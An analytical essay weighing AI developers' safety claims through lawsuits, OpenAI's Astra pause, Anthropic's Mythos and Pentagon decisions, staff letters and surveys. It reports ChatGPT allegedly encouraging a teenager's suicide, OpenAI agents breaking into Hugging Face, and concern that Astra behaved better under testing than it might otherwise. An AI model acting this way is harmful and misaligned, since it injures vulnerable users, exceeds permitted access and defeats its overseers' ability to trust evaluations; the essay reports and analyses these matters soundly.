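Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not stop the conversations.

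The Raines' most important claim about OpenAI's safety work is that the company squeezed months of planned testing into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event. The Washington Post also reported in July 2024, citing people familiar with the launch, that OpenAI had compressed its safety testing into a week. An unnamed OpenAI employee told the newspaper that the company had "basically failed at the process". A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

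Even if the allegation is true, it does not prove that longer testing would have saved Adam Raine. The newspaper described tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, and another month of them might have revealed nothing about long conversations with a suicidal teenager. The Raines' case would be stronger if they could show that OpenAI had planned tests of such conversations and dropped them. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they also alleged that the company had twice weakened its instructions on suicide before Adam's death.

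OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that Adam had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing safeguards. The last argument is a weak defence of the safeguards, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public can expect some teenagers to ignore its terms.

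On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. The admission concerned the product in general, not the cause of Adam's death. The company introduced parental controls the following month.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how much ChatGPT adds to the risk of suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide even if ChatGPT harmed nobody, and it may have helped others stay alive. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar people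 who did and did not use it.

OpenAI's tests suggest there was room to improve. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, OpenAI judged that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the earlier GPT-5. The test doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, but OpenAI has so many users that even a failure rate much lower than 9% would affect many people.

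An early ruling came in an older case against a smaller company, Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia had sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would amount to a legal wrong. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026. The ruling exposed AI companies to more legal risk, but neither it nor the settlements established that a chatbot had caused a death.

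Lawsuits can still produce evidence that voluntary disclosure does not. The Raines' lawyers can demand OpenAI's testing schedules and internal messages, and can question its staff under oath, including on matters the company would prefer to leave out of a review. But much of that evidence may stay private if the parties settle.

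## Decisions in which safety cost a developer something

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for the Georgetown University think tank CSET, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner describe four kinds of costly signals, which would be too expensive for a company that did not mean them. The kinds differ in when the sender pays and whether it can recover the money.

A developer ties its hands by making a public promise, such as a commitment to test its models, that would be embarrassing to break. Its reputation suffers only if it backs down, as Anthropic's did when critics attacked it for dropping its pause commitment. Sunk costs come at the start and can't be recovered, as when a developer builds a facility for testing models. Instalment costs fall due later, as when a developer agrees to years of checks on how it uses its chips. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the developer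 can recover some of the money. For instance, research into making models easier to interpret is expensive but may lead to a better product.

Whatever its kind, a signal has to cost the right amount. Suppose that looking careful is worth b to a developer in sales, recruits and goodwill, and that the signal costs c. A careless developer will send it if b is greater than c. A careful developer also values the reduction in risk, at v, so it will send the signal if b + v is greater than c. The signal therefore tells them apart only when

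b < c < b + v

Suppose, with invented figures, that b is $300 million and v is $400 million. Both developers would accept a delay that cost $200 million, so accepting it would not show which one is careful. Only the careful one would accept a delay that cost $500 million, and neither would accept one that cost $1 billion.

Even a signal of the right size can become less reliable over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial beside what the sender could later gain by breaking its word, and that the sender's leaders or aims may change. Both problems also apply to companies. A developer that gives up a month of sales now might not give up a year of sales once its models are worth far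 more.

### The comparison that angered Altman

Toner was on OpenAI's board when *Decoding Intentions* came out in October 2023. One of its case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4, but Imbrie and his co-authors thought the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed the card by setting off a rush among competitors. They viewed Anthropic more favourably because it had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. They classed the delay as an instalment cost.

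The comparison was open to challenge because OpenAI had also spent about six months on safety work between training GPT-4 and releasing it. Altman objected on other grounds. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that he had reprimanded Toner and told colleagues by email that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the report as academic work. That month the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. She later said that after the report appeared, Altman had misled other directors to try to remove her. The board's stated reason was broader, so the quarrel alone does not explain the dismissal.

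Altman's reaction suggests he thought that looking less careful than a rival would do OpenAI considerable harm. If he was right, b is large, and even a careless developer has reason to make sacrifices to be seen as careful.

### OpenAI's delay of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

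After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

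OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had set out in advance what should happen at this point.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
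|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards and security standards | Paused Astra work that fell short of its new rules and continued the rest |
| Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development | Isolated its test environments, encrypted copies of the model and monitored its use of tools |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Was still rewriting the framework on 18 August |
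| Let the company's leaders decide, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Followed this process and published a summary of the safeguards report |

OpenAI probably complied with the framework's literal terms. The halt applies only to a model that has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI did not conclude that its model had done so until 1 September. The halt can also end once the company has specified its standards, so OpenAI could satisfy that rule by writing them down, although it still needed working safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical models. OpenAI had about 16 months to do so before Astra, but it was defining new security requirements in the summer of 2026, while a valuable model awaited release.

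The argument that the framework worked is that a test result changed what OpenAI did. The company disclosed the result within a day, tightened its security and limited access to the most dangerous abilities. It also justified the release by the strength of its safeguards, not by the framework's exception for cases where rivals are less careful. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Toner calls the pause a positive sign. She argues that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. Her praise carries extra weight because she had criticised OpenAI before.

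Sceptics can argue that the delay changed little. The large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so the pause may not have delayed the September release. According to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on LessWrong, the next version, 6.1, already existed when Astra came out, and OpenAI could do most of the training for such a model within a week. The safeguards that OpenAI spent August building would therefore soon have to contain a newer model. The critique also argues that some of Astra's better behaviour in tests may be a warning sign.

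Delaying one model also does not change how rivals build theirs. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warns that other companies might go further with designs that make a model's chain of thought harder to read, even if OpenAI does not. He wants an industry-wide technical standard.

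### What the delay cost OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that does not cover the pause. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was taking in $2 billion a month, a rate at which it would take in $15 million in less than six hours.

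The delay to the release may have cost more. OpenAI never published a planned release date, so nobody outside can say how late Astra was, but the August warning can hardly have delayed it by more than 27 days. If the model was going to raise revenue by 10% (an invented figure), a delay of that length would have cost

10% × 27 / 365 ≈ 0.7% of a year's revenue

Monitoring may be the larger expense because it continues. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If running those models took a tenth of the company's total computing power, the overhead would be about 2% of the total. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, so the cost grows with sales. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*,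 this is an instalment cost, and it is better evidence of lasting care than a two-week pause, as long as OpenAI keeps paying it.

OpenAI chose to slow down, but it was under pressure because California's law requires it to follow its own framework and its agents had just attacked another company. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. A developer that cared only about its staff and its coming share offering might therefore have done the same. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered the news of the delay, which counts slightly in its favour.

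Rivals gained little visible advantage from OpenAI's delay. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, along with Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, on 1 September, two days before Astra went on sale. OpenAI said Astra was better than Anthropic's most advanced models, so OpenAI seems to have stayed near the front despite the delay.

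Outsiders could check when OpenAI released Astra and who had access, but they had to rely on the company's word that training had stopped. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* explains that the evidence needed to prove such claims can expose trade secrets or weaken security. It suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing everything behind it. This approach would suit a pause, because training a large model uses a lot of computing power and an auditor could look for a drop in use. Judging whether the new safeguards were good enough is much harder. OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report, partly because the full version could help attackers.

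### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

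The credits equaled roughly 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was about $30 billion at the time. They cost the company less than their face value because the price of using the model included more than the expense of running it. The larger sacrifice was the sales Anthropic gave up until June, when it released a safer version. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Nobody outside the company knows how much the public would have spent on Mythos in those two months.

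The decision also had commercial advantages. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell is one of the strongest ways to advertise it. The organisations with access included some of the world's largest technology companies, and once their credits ran out, Anthropic charged them five times the price of its best public model. Mythos was also expensive to run, so a company short of computing power might have limited access anyway. In the inequality, b was large and c may have been modest, so the restricted release is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

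The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that month and found that it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model the institute had tested before had completed such an attack. This result is stronger evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the danger. Publicising such abilities also had a drawback. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the abilities prompted regulatory scrutiny.

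Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos, since by its own account its safety policy did not require the restriction. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) describes a case from June in which Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday, after the US Commerce Department sent a private letter restricting foreign access to it. Customers lost access to a valuable model in both cases, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 is weak evidence of how careful Anthropic is, because the government had intervened.

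Rivals do not appear to have taken advantage by selling an equally capable model to everyone. OpenAI introduced a restricted cybersecurity model a week after Mythos, and in September it released Astra in stages. One would expect this if Amodei's "race to the top" were working, but also if companies had found that restricted access was good for business. OpenAI's restriction on Astra was much shorter, however. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got Astra first and paying customers were due to follow within days.

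### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following February the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, even after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to punish the company. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep a supplier out of military work, including work for other contractors.

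Even the full $200 million from the contract would have been only 1.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion. The designation threatened much more. In a March court filing, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though Anthropic was suing to overturn the designation and so had an interest in stressing the harm. Anthropic's annualized revenue still more than doubled between February and April, but it might have grown faster without the dispute.

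In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

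OpenAI, a rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but critics doubted that its wording would enforce them. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Anthropic also gained from the refusal. Its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend, and the refusal probably helped it recruit people who dislike military uses of AI. But the company could hardly have counted on these gains to make up for billions of dollars in lost business, and Hegseth had made his threat before it gave its final answer. The refusal is therefore better evidence than the restricted release of Mythos that Anthropic will accept a loss on principle. It is also easier to check, even though the negotiations were mostly private, because the government had every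 reason to contradict a false account and both sides had to defend their accounts in court.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved, which is a safety concern, but its objection to surveillance was about civil liberties. Neither exception limited how fast the company could build stronger models, and critics such as Russell worry mostly about that pace. In the same week that it defied the Pentagon, Anthropic published the version of its safety policy that dropped the general promise to pause.

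### Releasing a model before its safety report

Google could have made a much smaller sacrifice for safety in March 2025 but did not. At the Seoul summit the year before, it had joined other developers in promising to be open about how they assess severe risks. On 25 March, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card (Google's name for a system card). It published a short one 22 days later, on 16 April. Google explained that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the document when the model became generally available.

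In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul to report on its safety testing. They objected to Google calling a model experimental when anyone could use it. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. The Seoul text did not set a deadline for such reports, so whether Google broke its promise depends on how one reads the text. A late report does not prove that Google skipped the tests, which it said it had carried out, but nobody outside the company could confirm this without the report.

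Waiting for the document would have delayed Gemini by about three weeks at most, and by less if Google had started writing sooner. OpenAI accepted a delay of perhaps similar length for Astra, though with far more public attention on it. Publishing on time requires little, so failing to do so counts against Google more than refusing a long and expensive pause would have.

OpenAI has left a similar gap. When it released GPT-5.4 in 2026, its system card covered the standard reasoning model but not the more powerful Pro version. It had earlier explained that GPT-5 Pro was the standard reasoning model with extra computing power for each answer, and that the standard model's safety results were a good enough guide. That argument is reasonable for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but much less convincing for tests of dangerous abilities, because customers pay for the Pro version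 to solve problems that the standard one cannot.

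## What employees, former employees and surveys say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts on X, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than to the press.

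Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in less than an hour and a half to Coxon's post about what AI builders believe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces both posts. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He did not endorse the charge that Anthropic acts irresponsibly. He wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

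Coxon and Hubinger agree that the danger is real and that people inside the companies know it, but they differ on what to do about it. Coxon wrote that the world might need costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that private companies should not make this decision alone. He left the industry, while Hubinger continued to work on alignment at Anthropic. Coxon's complaint was that researchers who see the hazards clearly carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Stanciuc points out that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake.

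Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it likely that he believes his own warning. His testimony supports the criticism that competition threatens safety, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

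Coxon's short stay also limits what he could have seen. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist quoted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Even four months is little time to learn how a company handles a difficult release, especially for someone who did not work on safety.

Several colleagues supported Coxon. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", and that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that there was no viable scientific plan yet for the risks of self-improving AI. Anthropic's official statement claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That could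 be true even if Wang is right, since a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still have no way to control superintelligence.

### Sincere belief and commercial motive

These replies are good evidence of what people at the companies believe, but the beliefs could still be wrong. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, argues that people who predict extinction mostly hear from others who agree with them. He also thinks the warnings are marketing, and takes the companies' failure to contradict Coxon as a sign that they consider such fears good for business.

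Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the warnings predate the companies. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about it. This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Claude, but weaker evidence against the view that AI companies are a bubble of like-minded people. People who already worried about superintelligence helped to found these companies and may have hired others like themselves.

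Hamiel's better objection is that people who predict extinction seldom explain how it would happen. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) separates the steps such a forecast combines. Developers would have to build an AI with dangerous abilities by a certain date and put those abilities to use, and the AI would then have to defeat the safeguards and kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. Hubinger's figure of 10% does not show which steps he considers likely, so outsiders cannot check it.

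### Leike, Kokotajlo and the promise not to criticise

Safety researchers had been leaving OpenAI with similar complaints for years. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Leike had run the team's work, so he was better placed than Coxon to say how OpenAI treated it. He joined Anthropic the same month, which suggests that he objected to OpenAI's behavior rather than to building frontier AI.

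Days after he resigned, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning the promise, and people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused even though, according to Alexander, this could have cost him $2 million. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power to take back shares. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

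Anthropic had put similar clauses in some of its severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. In October the company added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that such clauses would not prevent people from raising safety concerns publicly.

In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports their claim that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and no law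 yet covered many of the risks they were worried about. They asked companies to

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation
- support open criticism by current and former staff
- not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

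### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

The next big letter had far more support, partly because it asked nothing of employers. On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that automating AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

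The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the first day's list of signatories as *Pacing the Frontier*. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon, Hubinger and Leike signed. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

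The open letter drew many signatures, but from a small share of staff. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, or may never have seen the letter. Support was stronger among senior people, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

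Signing was also easy at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most signatures, because both endorsed the letter and Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's total, signed anonymously. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern about automated AI research extends well beyond safety teams, but it does little to show that staff would oppose their employers over it.

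Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the letter understated the danger. He said experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed in that way about its chance of collapse. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording was soft but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. As a result, readers cannot tell from the letter how worried a typical signatory is.

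Staff took a greater risk earlier in 2026, when they signed a letter opposing business that their own companies wanted (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist the Pentagon's demand for looser limits on military AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The letter concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons and did not address whether the companies could control future models.

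### Why worried people stay

Coxon described the most common reason for staying when he wrote that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. Hubinger makes a more specific case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay he adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. He argues that most current models are fairly well aligned despite some problems. If he is right, researchers still have time to work on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence, and a company with frontier models is a useful place to do it.

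Hubinger has also described finding Anthropic's safety mistakes as one of his team's core responsibilities. He did so in *evhub's shortform*, a LessWrong post under his username, where he asked the public what the company should do differently. He added that he would read every answer but probably not reply, to avoid revealing anything private. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often Anthropic takes its internal critics' advice.

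Other people stay because they want the benefits AI could bring. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the July letter but does not favour stopping, and hopes AI will help eliminate disease. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, who has made a career in AI safety, wants the option of a slowdown because researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. Nobody can offer him that trade, so he gave up nothing by saying so, though he may well mean it. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still give up their shares if Anthropic's planned stock market listing made them worth far more.

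Current employees have the most recent knowledge of a company, but their salaries, shares and friendships give them reasons to think well of it, and they need to believe that their work is worth doing. People who resign in protest need to believe that they were right to leave. Both groups are most convincing when what they say conflicts with these motives, as when Hubinger admitted that his employer had no plan and Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

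### What silence means now

Most employees say nothing in public, and what their silence means depends on what would happen to them if they spoke. California's AI safety law, SB 53, prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done about the report.

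The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not have qualified. It does not cover posts on X or interviews with journalists.

A California law that predates SB 53 protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an engineer who sees a company break its framework can now report a suspected violation with the same protection. This addresses part of the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can extend to people who go public, for example when they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent, but it mainly helps people who work in Europe.

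An example with invented numbers shows how much such protection could matter. Suppose that a company is hiding a serious danger and that 50 employees know. If contracts and fear leave each of them with only a 1% chance of speaking out, the probability that all of them stay quiet is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

A company with no such secret would be silent too. An outsider who had thought the two cases equally likely would therefore still see a 38% chance that the company was hiding something. If legal protection raised each person's chance of speaking to 10%, the probability of silence would fall to

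0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

and an outsider who heard nothing could be fairly confident that the company was not hiding such a danger.

Real employees do not decide independently whether to speak out. They share managers and lawyers, and seeing what happens to the first person who speaks may encourage or frighten the others. Many also own shares that could soon be worth a great deal, and nearly all owe their employer confidentiality. A report to the attorney general might never become public. For these reasons, silence from OpenAI's staff is still far from conclusive, though it is better evidence now than it was before May 2024, when the company could threaten people's shares. It is also no evidence about dangers that nobody inside a company has noticed.

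### What researchers and the public think

Surveys partly avoid the problem of self-selection, because researchers can answer anonymously without resigning or posting anything. The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents results, released in September 2026, from a 2024 survey of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to Alexander, who describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of most of its power. He also reports that 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

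Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is therefore not unusual among AI researchers, although it covered only human deaths in the next decade. The survey question had no deadline and combined extinction with disempowerment. Hamiel objects that losing power is quite different from dying, and says his own estimate for disempowerment is above zero.

The wording of a survey question can change the results a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about fully automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The answers are better evidence that many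 researchers take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. Before a Harvard event about existential risk from AI, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, compared with a median of 5% on a similar question in the 2023 survey. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded to their survey at similar rates. This is reassuring, but the more worried members of each group may still have been more likely to reply.

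Smaller studies can reach people inside the companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. This difference fits Hamiel's theory of a bubble, but it could also arise if company researchers had seen evidence that academics had not.

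None of these surveys asked whether AI companies manage the danger well. The Pew Research Center came closer in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reports 2024 polls of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. In those polls, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That question covers privacy and jobs as well as catastrophe, and few members of the public can know how a developer tests its models. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. People in industry may know more about how careful companies are, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers.

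## What spending and lobbying reveal about priorities

What a company spends money on can differ from what its leaders and staff say they care about. The best-known attempt to measure spending on AI safety counted employees. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) concluded that investment in safety jobs looked like "a rounding error" beside the money for making models more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, about 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

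Parmy Olson called the estimate rough, and Mentat objects that it leaves "safety" undefined. The definition matters a great deal. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 30 work only on safety, and another 200 spend a quarter of their time on misuse filters, monitoring or refusal training. Safety staff make up 3% of the company counting only full-time specialists, 8% counting total hours, and 23% counting everybody who contributes. The company could accurately quote 23% and a critic 3%.

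Counts can also overstate safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a "safety team" may spend much of its time improving the product. Estimates for the whole field have the same problem. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the analyst explained that the count relied on guesses about what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff worked on AI safety. A reader asked why the count included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI.

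The gap between OpenAI's 200 and xAI's two or three is harder to explain by differing definitions, and it is consistent with xAI's F in the AI Safety Index. The 3.4% average is much weaker evidence of whether the other three companies do enough.

Headcounts also miss computing power, which may now be the scarcer resource. The monitoring that adds about 20% to the cost of running OpenAI's most closely watched models needs few extra staff. No developer routinely publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety, so Gan had to assume one, 5%, for the model of the AI race. Gan also had to assume how much safety a larger share would buy:

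speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

By this formula, a company that quadrupled the share to 20% would learn only one and a half times as fast. Nobody has measured the true relationship, but it is unlikely to be proportional, so a company that spends twice as much on safety as its rival is not necessarily twice as safe.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

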